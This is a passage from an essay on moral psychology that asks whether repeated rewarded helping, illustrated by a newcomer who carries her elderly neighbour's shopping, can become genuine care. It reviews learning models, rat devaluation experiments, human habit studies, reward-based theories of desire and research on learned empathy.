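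When the favours stop and he goes on thanking her, the value of the thanks drops to 7.1 in the first week. The value of the bags rises from 6.2 to 6.8, because the thanks were still worth 8.9 when she got to the door. It rises very slightly again in the second week, then begins to fall. After ten unrewarded weeks, the thanks are worth only 1.0, but the bags are still worth 3.1.

So the pull of helping increases for two weeks after the payoff has gone. Few of Allport's examples look as much like a motive becoming independent, yet a two-line formula produces this increase without any new motive. Longer chains make the effect last longer, but it still fades eventually.

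### Knowing that the favours have ended

A learner of this sort finds out that a reward has stopped only when it fails to arrive. The newcomer, however, can see that the neighbour's car has gone, and she could use that knowledge at once. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares these two ways of choosing. A planner works out the value of an act from what it knows about where the act will lead. If the newcomer plans this way, the value of the shopping falls to zero as soon as she knows there will be no more Thursdays. A learner that relies on stored values has only the number 8.9, which news about Thursdays can't change.

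Planning takes time and memory, and errors build up with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value may be out of date. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain does both and acts on whichever estimate is more certain. In their simulations, planning guides behavior early on, because a planner can apply each new experience to its whole map immediately. After long training, stored values guide behavior instead, but only for acts some distance from the reward. Planning still guides the last step, as well as behavior in tasks where two different acts earn two different rewards.

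The same pattern appears in rats. Rats trained long enough to keep pressing a lever after its food has been devalued are still more sensitive to the devaluation at the final step, going to the food tray, although Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence on the tray is more limited. Rats that have learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another stay sensitive to the value of each food even after long training.

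The newcomer's life is much more like the task with the lever and the chain than the one with a single lever, because her neighbour gave her both childcare and a car, and she had plenty of other things to do with a Saturday. If the theory carries over to people, she was probably planning all along and should have stopped helping within a week or two of the car being sold. Something other than an old stored value would then have to explain why she carried on. Applying a theory of lever-pressing to her is risky, but the learning theorist proposed this explanation.

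### Full rats and poisoned pellets

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these experiments to a disagreement between two early theories of learning. Edward Thorndike thought that reward stamps in a link between a situation and an act, after which the act no longer involves any thought of the reward. Edward Tolman thought that the animal learns what the act leads to. If Tolman was right, a rat should press less when pressing stops producing food or when the rat no longer wants the food. The newcomer faced the first kind of change when the favours ended. She would face the second if her son joined a Thursday football club and she no longer needed the neighbour's offer, even though it still stood.

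Early experimenters made food worthless to rats by feeding them first. *Principles of Psychology* reports that a rat trained to press a bar for food will not press it straight after a meal. It also describes an experiment in which Perin (1942) gave four groups of rats the same training at the same level of hunger, then stopped the food and tested them after 1, 3, 16 or 23 hours without eating. The hungrier rats pressed more before they gave up. In 1945, Koch and Daniel found that full rats hardly performed even a habit trained to its maximum strength.

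These results seem to count against Allport, although they conflict with those of Dodson, whose rats kept performing a task after eating their fill. But feeding a rat until it is full makes the pellet worthless and also removes the hunger that energises everything the rat does to get food. An animal acting purely from habit might need some hunger to get started, so a well-fed rat that does nothing is not necessarily responding to the pellet's lost value.

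Adams's 1982 experiment avoided this problem by devaluing the food with nausea, which makes rats dislike the food without reducing their hunger. His hungry rats had pressed a lever for sugar pellets, some for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. In the test, the lever produced no pellets. As De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a rat that received pellets again could learn during the test that pressing was pointless. Without pellets, it can cut down only if it already knows that the lever leads to pellets and can judge that it no longer wants them. The rats with 100 rewarded presses cut down, and those with 500 did not.

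Damage to different brain regions also separates the two kinds of control. According to Daw and colleagues, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to the value of the food however long they train. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex press for food they don't want, even after little training.

Allport could cite Adams's heavily trained rats as support, since their pressing no longer depended on wanting the pellet, but they would support only the perseverative kind of autonomy. The result also covers only what the rats did in a test without food, and it gives no reason to think they would have kept pressing indefinitely if no food came.

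### Five failed attempts to create habits in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation, although psychologists had long assumed that people would behave like Adams's rats. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments. In each, people learned to respond to signals in order to get or avoid something, and the researchers then made one of the outcomes worthless.

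| Task | People | Training compared | After one outcome became worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Responses fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected shock and 2 for the live one |
| Avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Responses fell by 79 percentage points for the removed earpiece and barely changed for the other |
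| Win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | People favoured the coins that still counted, whichever training they had had |
| Win M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | Presses for the unwanted snack fell by 0.24 a second after short training and 0.40 after long |
| Win M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | Presses for the unwanted snack fell by 1.1 a second after short training and 1.65 after long |

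None of the five experiments produced more habit with more training. The noise experiment came closest, but the people with the most practice showed no more sign of habit than those with the least. The two snack experiments repeated the earlier successful study, which had 31 participants. In both, people with more training cut back on the unwanted snack slightly more than those with less.

The researchers interpret this result cautiously, because people did make some pointless responses in every experiment, most of all in the snack tasks. Three days may also be too short for a habit to form. One diary study found that a new everyday habit takes 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254. Habits also clearly exist outside laboratories. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not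 in a meeting room.

In a small finding from the popcorn version of the snack task, people with longer training were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to, but they stopped pressing for the snack they were tired of just as readily as everyone else. So the newcomer's helping could come to feel automatic and still depend on its purpose.

More recent experiments have had some success inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a game-like phone app, used in ordinary life, made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged users, who trained and won the most, were *more* likely to stay goal-directed. This fits poorly with the idea that reward simply accumulates into habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in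 about an hour. The first version required excluding roughly half the participants, and a later one about 30 per cent. Nobody has yet checked whether the task identifies people with strong habits in daily life.

The human results also weaken the case for linking habits to stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people's reliance on stored values in one task did not predict how they responded to devaluation in another. An exploratory analysis in the phone-app study found that learning by stored values was associated with goal-directed behaviour. Daw and colleagues' theory may therefore describe rats better than it describes people.

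This evidence weakens the two explanations of the newcomer's helping that rely only on her past. Healthy adults who work for a simple payoff mostly ease off when they stop wanting it, even after thousands of repetitions. It would be surprising if about a hundred trips with shopping bags had made her less able to notice that the favours had ended. If she is still carrying the bags a year later, she is probably getting something out of it or wants something from it, which could be the neighbour's welfare.

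### Why a surviving habit is not care

Even if her helping is a habit that would survive any change in what the favours are worth to her, it would still not be care. Surviving devaluation shows that an act no longer depends on its old outcome, but not whether it now depends on a new one.

Care also depends on an outcome, how the neighbour fares, so there are two outcomes to devalue. If the helper's son no longer needs minding, the neighbour's favours are worthless to her, and she carries on whether she is acting from habit or from care. The test with the charity's meals separates habit from care because it makes her food useless to the neighbour. If she kept bringing it, she would be acting from habit, like Adams's heavily trained rat, which worked for pellets it would not have eaten.

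Strengthening a habit also does not bring it any closer to care. In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, Webb and colleagues gave people if-then plans, of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". The plans disrupted a response that participants had practised in the laboratory for five days, but they did not break unwanted smoking habits. Nicotine complicates the comparison, but a smoker who has planned to stop and lights up anyway is persisting in something he would rather not do, and we would not say he had come to value it for its own sake.

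Borrowed value is harder to separate from care, because the neighbour's smile could also reward the letter-reading. To tell them apart, the newcomer would need a chance to help him in a way that won't make him smile. For example, he might be hiding his falls from his doctor and be furious with anyone who reported them. Someone who works for his smiles would have good reason to keep quiet, so reporting the falls would suggest that she cares about him.

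### Decades without a payoff

Motives that last for decades after the reward has gone are the hardest for a learning theorist to explain. Suppose the newcomer carries the neighbour's shopping every Saturday for thirty years, about 1,560 times, without receiving a favour, and the act still has half its old value at the end. For V to fade that slowly, the learning rate a has to be about 0.00044. But a also sets how fast V rises, so a newcomer with so small an a would have learned almost nothing from the favours. Two years of weekly favours worth 10 each would have raised V to only about 0.45.

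The theorist could suggest that value rises quickly and falls slowly, with a separate a for each. This fits the thirty years but not the experiments that made the theory attractive. The rats in Perin's study eventually went five minutes without a press, which they would not have done if value took decades to fall.

A better reply is that learned value fades only when people repeat the experience without the reward, and some people never do. Allport's sailor became a banker and still craved the sea. He had made no voyages without the reward since then, so nothing had lowered his estimate of life at sea. A good deal of nostalgia may work like this. The reply doesn't explain the reluctant mother, who spent thousands of days with a son who gave her little but trouble.

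To explain the mother's devotion, the theorist has to appeal to rewards that Allport overlooked, such as an occasional kind word from the son or relief from guilt. These are plausible, and an occasional reward can keep behaviour going for a very long time. Slote's suggestion that learned kindness would die out if *every* basic reward stopped is hard to refute, since some reward nearly always remains. But the theorist should say beforehand which reward sustains the mother's devotion, and predict that her devotion will fade once that reward stops. If the son stops speaking to her, she still stands by him, and the theorist keeps proposing new rewards to explain why, the theory no longer predicts anything.

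In both learning rules, r is also fixed. A free Thursday is worth 10 to the newcomer when she first gets one, a bag of shopping on the neighbour's table is worth nothing to her in itself, and learning changes neither figure. If two years of Saturdays could change them, so that she found it directly rewarding for the neighbour to have food in the house, her motive would no longer depend on the favours and need not fade if they stopped.

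## Theories on which reward learning creates new intrinsic desires

Some philosophers hold that the things a person wants for their own sake are the things that reward her, where a reward is, as in learning theory, whatever strengthens the behaviour that led to it. If they are right, the newcomer cares about her neighbour once his doing well is itself a reward to her, and two years of helping him on Saturdays might have made it one.

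### Desire as whatever drives learning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that a creature's desires determine which outcomes can drive its reward-based learning. The newcomer wanted her son to be safe, so having him safe on Thursdays reinforced her helping the neighbour. If the neighbour had paid her in whisky and she didn't drink, the whisky would not have reinforced her helping.

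Dretske did not offer a complete theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but his student Timothy Schroeder did in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). For Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A person who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it, but Schroeder treats these as effects of the desire rather than parts of it. He looked for a single cause of these effects in the brain and settled on the reward system, a set of structures that release dopamine.

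Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly restated the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They write that to have an intrinsic desire for P is "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes a matching step back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to take that step next time, and the smile was a reward.

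It follows that Juan wanted the smile in some sense, but probably not for itself. On Pober's account, he plausibly wanted it as an instance of something else, such as his partner's approval. Arpaly and Schroeder call this a realizer desire. Similarly, if the newcomer wants her neighbour to fare well, she will want him to eat tonight, because eating is part of faring well. The example also shows how little a learning signal reveals by itself. The newcomer learned from her neighbour's smile too, and it could have stood for his approval, his welfare or a free Thursday.

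### Where a new intrinsic desire comes from

To tell these apart, Schroeder counts a representation as an intrinsic desire only if it can keep sending reward signals whether or not it stays associated with anything else, according to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the newcomer's first months, the thought of the neighbour's full larder doesn't meet this condition, since it produces a reward signal only because a full larder leads to a free Thursday. So she doesn't yet desire the full larder intrinsically, however hard she works for it.

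On Schroeder's model, one intrinsic desire can give rise to another. When something a person intrinsically desires comes about, it triggers a dopamine signal that affects what she does next and helps produce new standing desires, which she has even while asleep or thinking about something else. The newcomer's desire for her son's safety might eventually change her brain so that the neighbour's welfare triggers reward signals on its own. To predict that it will, though, we would need to know when the signal stops depending on her desire for her son's safety, which is the same question Bertocci put to Allport.

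Schroeder's condition is also very strict. He concludes that even the desire for food is instrumental, because it varies with appetite and serves unconscious desires to keep blood sugar, salt and so on close to fixed levels. The review calls it a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only these steady levels for their own sake. If the desire for food doesn't meet the condition, it is hard to be confident that the newcomer's concern for her neighbour does.

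The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a simpler example of how new desires form. Someone tries an unfamiliar food, finds it rewarding, and her reward system causes her to form an intrinsic desire for it. But if desiring something is the same as constituting it as a reward, then she desired the food before the first bite, because it could already reward her, and tasting it seems to have revealed the desire rather than created it.

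Pober makes a similar complaint with the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. The original theory implies that she had desired frog legs all along. Its defenders can say that she had always wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that she formed a new desire.

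Allport's reluctant mother had much the same experience as Marge. If the child was rewarding to her from the moment she got to know him, the original theory implies that practice revealed a desire she already had, while Pober would say that she gained a new one. Either way, only her expectations changed. Neither account includes Allport's claim that a means had turned into an end.

### Desire as expected reward

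Pober's own theory builds on the fact that the reward system tracks both the reward a person is receiving and the reward she is about to receive. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that registers received reward, while Pober identifies them with the part that computes expected reward. On his view, to desire P is to expect, through this system, that P will be rewarding. A conscious belief that one will like P isn't enough.

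Pober illustrates the difference with Homer, who buys a Milky Way because he loved them as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. On the original theory, Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood, only a taste he wrongly believed it would have. Pober thinks Homer very much wanted it, as anyone watching him would surely say.

Pober's main argument is that received reward comes too late to explain why someone tries to get a thing. A desire is supposed to explain that, so it has to be active before she gets the thing. He cites an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, published in 1992, in which monkeys earned apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons responded instead to the light, which signaled that it was time to act.

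Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because an expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, and a desire is neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in what a person should do when the world doesn't match it. Suppose someone both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and the day turns out grey. She should give up the belief, but the desire would give her a reason to change the weather if she had a machine that could do so. The reply seems sound, since nothing prevents the brain from using a prediction as a target.

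The theories disagree about the newcomer once the favours stop. After ten rewarded trips, her stored estimate for delivering the shopping was 8.9, and nothing has corrected it yet. Arpaly and Schroeder would regard that estimate as an outdated prediction, whereas Pober's formula implies that she desires that the neighbour have his shopping, just as Homer desired the Milky Way.

It is harder to say whether she desires it *intrinsically*. Pober's fuller statement ties each desire to something directly rewarding, so a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice. The delivered shopping was a sign of Thursdays, so by that statement she desires the Thursdays. Pober warns against equating such signs with instrumental desires. He adds in a note that a person can come to desire a sign intrinsically, and cites the philosopher Peter Railton on how this happens.

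Pober can therefore separate intrinsic from instrumental desire only by asking which things reward her directly, which means relying on received reward, the part of the system his theory was meant to replace. We can't tell from an expectation of 8.9 whether the reward will come from the shopping itself or from what follows. So his theory is more convincing about what moves her on a particular Saturday than about whether she has gained a new end.

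### Can the reward function itself change?

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks whether learning can turn a neutral outcome into something a person values in itself. In Rigoli's example, a person's reward function assigns 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate inside it. Experience changes the person's beliefs about where the chocolate is, and Rigoli asks whether it can also change the value assigned to the fridge.

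A change of this kind would keep the newcomer helping. When only the favours mattered, her estimate fell from 8.9 towards 0 and she gave up after five trips. If she has come to value the neighbour's having food at 4 for its own sake, the estimate falls towards 4 instead. It is about 4.5 after ten trips and never drops below 3, the level below which a trip would not be worth the effort.

Animals that work for a conditioned reinforcer may be working for what it predicts, so their behavior doesn't show that they value the reinforcer itself. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water, then devalued the sugar with nausea, as Adams had devalued his pellets. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, they pressed it. They were not pressing to get sugar, because they no longer valued it, and they were not acting from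 an old habit, because pressing for the cue was new to them. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

An experiment Rescorla published in 1980 suggests that a signal's distance from the original reward affects whether animals keep reacting to it after the reward loses its value. The animals learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the cue, without ever hearing the tone before food. After Rescorla devalued the food, they stopped reacting to the cue but still reacted to the tone. If this applies to people, the neighbour's full larder, which predicted his thanks, might keep its value better than the thanks, which predicted the favours. But Rescorla measured conditioned reactions, and researchers have yet to check whether animals would work for such a tone.

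A reward can also be the absence of something bad. Animals prefer options that produce a signal they have learned to associate with not being shocked. The devotion of the mother in Allport's example might have gained value in the same way, as a sign that nobody was about to blame her. But researchers have not yet shown that animals seek the safety signal for its own sake.

Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured this kind of learning because planning is demanding. Money leads to good things in most circumstances, so a brain that treats it as an end doesn't have to work out each time what the money will bring. He also conjectures that a means gains more value if it leads to reward in many different contexts. This would at least answer Bertocci, but it is open to McDougall's old objection, since walking is useful in more contexts than almost anything else.

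### Catching an aim from someone else

People may also acquire ends by watching others, inferring what they want, and coming to want it too, without receiving any reward. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. The newcomer's son, for example, might see her carry the bags upstairs every week and begin to want the old man to have his dinner. This could easily be mistaken for functional autonomy, but his desire would never have been a means to anything.

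Most of the evidence that reward learning creates new intrinsic desires is open to other explanations. In an experiment by Aarts and colleagues, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money harder, but only if they were already interested in it. In other studies, participants made choices on behalf of another person, and their own preferences shifted towards that person's. But that person had been giving feedback on their choices, so approval may have caused the shift.

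Rigoli finds the clearest support in a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer made no difference to their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children had done to get them, the discs improved their performance. Because the children had never experienced the discs together with any other reward, Rigoli argues that they had come to want the discs for their own sake. But the children may reasonably have suspected that the discs were good for something, since they had seen adults handing them out to others.

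### Goals that people choose from memory

Past reward may also influence which goals people adopt. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed that people use stored values to pick a goal and then plan how to reach it. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), Kool, Cushman and Gershman give the example of a journalist who adopts the goal "get interviews" today because it was a good goal yesterday, without working out why it is worthwhile. The journalist still has to plan how to get each interview, since interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident.

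In the experiment, participants chose between two of four possible actions on each trial. Each action usually led to either a blue state or a red one, so a participant's choice showed which colour they were aiming for. Occasionally the action led to a green state instead, where they might receive a reward. Green was equally unlikely after every action, so a reward there gave no reason to prefer any of them. Yet participants who chose action 1, which usually led to blue, and were rewarded in green became more likely to choose action 3 later, which also usually led to blue. This suggests that the reward had strengthened the goal of reaching blue and not just the action they had taken. Cushman and Morris found this effect in several experiments.

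This finding further weakens the test with the hospital letters. If the favours strengthened the goal of seeing that the neighbour is all right, the newcomer would plan new ways to achieve it, such as reading him the letters, even if the goal had only a learned value.

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, studied what happens after rewards stop. Their 86 participants judged fields of moving shapes by colour, shape or direction of motion. For each person, correct answers under one of these rules had an 85 per cent chance of earning a reward, compared with 15 per cent under the other two. After nearly 600 trials and a six-minute break, participants did another 192 trials, knowing these carried no rewards.

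Participants were still more accurate under the rule that used to bring high rewards, with odds of a correct answer about 15 per cent higher, and they were 1.7 per cent faster. The researchers had also expected them to be worse at switching away from that rule, as people with a habit would be, but found no evidence of this. So reward can leave people better at pursuing a goal without making it harder for them to switch to another. These results don't show whether reward made participants want to follow the rule, since someone can be good at sorting shapes by colour without caring about it.

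Researchers also disagree about the underlying mechanism. Behaviour that looks like the product of stored values could instead come from planning with sequences of actions that people treat as single units. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments to separate these explanations and found evidence that people use both stored values and action sequences.

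### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the enjoyment of it. His research gives sceptics about altruism a reason to doubt that everyone who adopts a goal expects to enjoy reaching it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers explores the distinction in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, but asks readers to cite *Addiction between Compulsion and Choice*, a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Berridge, because the two pieces overlap heavily.

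When experimenters stimulate one small region of an animal's ventral striatum, the animal smacks its lips more over its food but eats no more than before. Lip-smacking is a sign of enjoyment in rats and human infants. When they stimulate a different region of the ventral striatum, the animal eats more vigorously and works harder for food, but shows no extra sign of enjoyment. In older experiments, people could press a button to stimulate sites near their striatum. They pressed it almost continually, but they didn't report pleasure and mostly felt an urge to press it again.

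Carruthers argues that the reward system can set up a goal directly, without the person seeing anything good about it. His everyday example is playing another round of solitaire after deciding to stop, while bored with the game and expecting no enjoyment even from winning. In late addiction, people can make elaborate plans to get a drug that they don't expect to enjoy and don't enjoy. Carruthers argues that this isn't habit. An unfamiliar way of taking the drug, such as snorting it instead of injecting it, will do just as well if it's the only one available. Addicts also become distressed when they can't get the drug, whereas interrupting a habit rarely upsets anyone.

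Arpaly and Schroeder would count only part of this as desire. Addiction makes the brain overestimate how rewarding the drug will be, and they think this adds a force beyond the desire itself. They use this extra force to explain why people judge a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight a little less harshly if the parent was taking cocaine rather than watching football. Pober holds that the inflated expectation is the desire itself, and on that view this explanation fails.

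The evidence on wanting makes it harder to assume that everyone who helps seeks a pleasant feeling. A sceptic can still argue that helpers seek relief from an urge, which addicts may well expect from taking a drug. But a person has to want the drug before lacking it can bother her, so the relief depends on a desire for something other than relief.

Wanting alone would be a strange kind of care. Suppose the favours had left the newcomer with only an urge to see that the neighbour was all right. She would go up every Saturday and feel agitated if something prevented her, but feel nothing on finding him well. She would count as caring about him if care is just an intrinsic desire for his welfare, but not on Jaworska's account, which holds that someone who cares is glad when the other person does well. Rigoli takes the reward function to concern wanting and not liking, so even proof that learning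 can change it would not show that the newcomer would be glad to find him well.

### Rival theories of desire and doubts about dopamine

Most philosophers define desire by action instead of learning. On the more careful versions of this view, the newcomer desires the neighbour's welfare if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will promote it. This is simpler than theories based on dopamine, and it fits the test with the hospital letters. But it counts too many dispositions as desires, as the philosopher Warren Quinn showed with the case of a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The man gets no pleasure from this and sees no reason to do it, so it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

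The action-based view may also be too narrow, because people want things they cannot bring about. If the neighbour were in intensive care, the newcomer could want him to recover while knowing she could do nothing to help. Defenders of the view can call this a wish rather than a desire, or say that she would still be disposed to act if she saw a way.

Schroeder's theory implies, oddly, that a creature that could never move or feel would have desires as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. It is also unclear whether, on his theory, an AI would still desire anything after its developers switched off its learning, even if it kept making and carrying out plans. On the action-based view, such an AI would still have desires.

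Others define desire by pleasure. Like Schroeder, Carolyn Morillo thought the reward system is the source of action, but she identified its dopamine release with pleasure and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. The evidence counts against this, because rats without a working reward system still appear to enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system. On another version, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems true and displeased when it doesn't. This fits the gladness in Jaworska's account of caring better than Schroeder's theory does.

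It is also uncertain what dopamine signals. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* points out that dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and that 14 per cent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain. Pober thinks the general idea of learning from prediction errors is safe, but he notes that researchers have questioned whether these structures compute reward at all. If they don't, Schroeder has identified desire with the wrong part of the brain. Someone could still define desire by reward-based learning wherever it happens in the brain, which is roughly Pober's position.

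The review of *In Praise of Desire* raises the more general worry that some desires may not come from the reward system. A person might want something because she judges it best, even if it is unrewarding. The reviewer adds that Arpaly and Schroeder are in effect proposing a kind of egoism, since on their theory reward to the agent drives every act. This seems mistaken, because "reward" here means whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, and the neighbour's recovery could be a reward in that sense. The newcomer would then be acting for his recovery, not for a benefit to herself. But the worry about judgement remains, and if it is right, she could have come to care in a way that none of these theories describes.

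### Predictions or rewards

The main remaining disagreement is whether learning changes only a person's predictions of reward or also what she finds rewarding. If it changes only predictions, two years of favours could not have made the newcomer care. She might still care because people are born finding some things about one another rewarding. Rigoli notes that very young children in every culture studied help others and seek to bond with them. The favours would then only have kept her in the old man's company long enough to discover what she found rewarding about him, as the dinner party did for Marge.

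Parkinson's experiment with rats is the best evidence that learning can also change what counts as a reward, but it is not conclusive. On Rigoli's account, the cue first acquired a stored value through ordinary learning, and that value then became part of the reward function. But acquired rewards lose their value when the original reward stops following them, which suggests that they are valued as predictions rather than as ends. Food, by contrast, doesn't lose its value to a hungry rat because the rat has eaten it many times. Unless an acquired value can eventually stop depending on further experience of the original reward, the newcomer's concern for her neighbour would fade, as McClelland predicted.

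Rigoli points to two findings that suggest an acquired reward may keep its value. The first is that after a conditioned reaction to a cue has faded in one place, it can return when the animal meets the cue somewhere else, so the cue's value was not entirely gone. It is not known whether the same is true of acquired rewards. The second is that people tend to form their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. But nobody knows how much of that is due to reward, and a parent's approval in childhood is a different kind of payoff from free childcare in adulthood.

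The experiments also used simple stimuli such as lights, tones and plastic discs, whereas no one can directly see or hear another person's welfare. Rigoli suggests that the brain might generalise from many concrete rewards to an abstract one, so that someone praised for sharing, visiting and lending might come to value being generous. He stresses that this is speculation. Valuing one's own generosity would also still not be the same as caring about the person helped.

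## Whether rewarding people for helping builds or weakens their care

The theories so far make different predictions about how much someone will help once the payoff has stopped, and experiments can test them. Suppose the newcomer had cared a little about her neighbour from the start, so that his having food in the house was worth 4 to her. Favours worth 10 would raise her estimate of a shopping trip's value towards 14. When the favours stopped, a learning theorist would expect the estimate to fall back towards 4. Allport would expect it to stay higher, as would anyone who thinks reward can change what people value. In the early 1970s, some social psychologists predicted that it would drop *below* 4, because she would have learned from the favours to think of helping as paid work.

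To decide between these predictions, we need to compare people whose help once earned them something with similar people whose help never did, at a time when neither group earns anything.

### Profiting from someone else's happiness

Zhang and Hackel (2025), in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether people can learn to find someone else's happiness rewarding. In four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, they made a cartoon character's feelings predict whether the participant would gain or lose money. As Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched the character go through good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show what they had won or lost. Some participants gained money when the character was happy, and others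 lost it.

The participants then saw the character in new scenes with no money at stake, and those who had profited from its happiness reported more empathy. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like, and sometimes they lost points by choosing the one it preferred. Those who had profited from its happiness were more likely to choose what it wanted, or at least hesitated longer before choosing something else.

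Few laboratory studies come closer to the newcomer's situation, and the result favours the view that a payoff can make someone else's welfare matter. Choosing gifts had never earned the participants anything, and it left them somewhat worse off. But the character's happiness may have had only borrowed value, like Wolfe's poker chips, which the chimpanzees wanted only because they could exchange them for grapes. If so, participants would lose interest after enough happy scenes that brought no reward, which a short experiment can't test.

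Some of the difference may also come from the other group losing sympathy, since people who had profited from the character's misfortunes might well have cooled towards it. That would fit a recent study that used a different method, *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, in which persuading participants that empathy is unlimited did not make them more empathic.

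### Unexpected kindness from a stranger

The newcomer's payoff also came from the neighbour himself, who was being kind to her. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, Hein, Engelmann and colleagues studied how receiving help affects empathy. Each of 38 Swiss men lay in a scanner expecting painful shocks to the hand. On each of 20 trials, another man could give up five Swiss francs to spare him. For 20 of the participants, this man had a typical name from the Balkans, a minority many Swiss people regarded with suspicion. For the other 18, he had a typical Swiss name. In both groups, the helper spared the participant on 15 of the 20 trials.

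Before and after these trials, the researchers measured activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that responds when people see others in pain. At first it responded more strongly to a Swiss man's pain than to a Balkan man's. Among participants whose helper had a Balkan name, the response to Balkan men's pain then increased, even though they were now watching a different man from the one who had helped them. The other group's response did not change in this way.

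The researchers explain this with prediction errors. The participants expected less of the Balkan helper, so his help surprised them more. Those whose brains responded more strongly to the surprise also showed a larger increase in empathy-related activity. Responses during the first five trials accounted for 62.5 per cent of the variation in this increase between participants, and responses in later trials did not explain significantly more.

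The learning rule used for the newcomer behaves similarly. If each favour closes a fifth of the gap between what she expects and what she gets, the first five favours produce 67 per cent of all the learning. This figure and the 62.5 per cent measure different things, but both suggest that early kindness matters most. So if the neighbour's favours made the newcomer fonder of him, they probably did so in the first couple of months. Allport's account, in which devotion grows through long practice, would need some other process.

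The participants received help but never gave any, so the study doesn't show that men with stronger insula responses would help others more. The insula activity is also ambiguous. Chakroff and Young (2014), in *The Prosocial Brain*, report that the anterior insula responds both to other people's pain and to members of groups a person dislikes. Hein and colleagues did find that people with stronger responses scored higher on a questionnaire about empathic concern, though the correlation was moderate (0.39). Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that the change lasted at least twenty minutes and that more research would be needed to find out whether it lasts longer.

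Later work has supported the role of surprise more than that of payment. Barts describes a 2022 study by Hein and others in which experiences that contradicted people's expectations brought their opinions of their own group and another group closer together. *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias* reports that money made people less inclined to favour their own group when choosing whom to approach, but left their impressions of the two groups as biased as before. In idw's *Financial incentives can motivate, but not convince* (2025), Hein compares this to giving a child ice cream for doing homework, which may get the homework done without changing how the child feels about it. She thinks incentives may be necessary to bring people together but are not enough to overcome prejudice.

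People can also become more empathic without any payoff. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) had women watch other people react to a stranger's pain. In the first of four studies, those who saw strong reactions came to report stronger feelings themselves, and the time they said they would spend helping the stranger rose from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. Those who saw weak reactions came to report weaker feelings, but the time they offered stayed about the same (24.7 minutes before, 26.5 after). Since both groups ended at roughly 26 minutes, the first group's apparent gain in helpfulness may partly reflect that it happened to start lower.

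### Cooperation carried over into one-off games

In Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue*, people cooperated because it paid, then had a chance to be generous when it didn't. They first played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 4 units of money, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 in one version of the game and 6 in the other, and the cooperator earned nothing.

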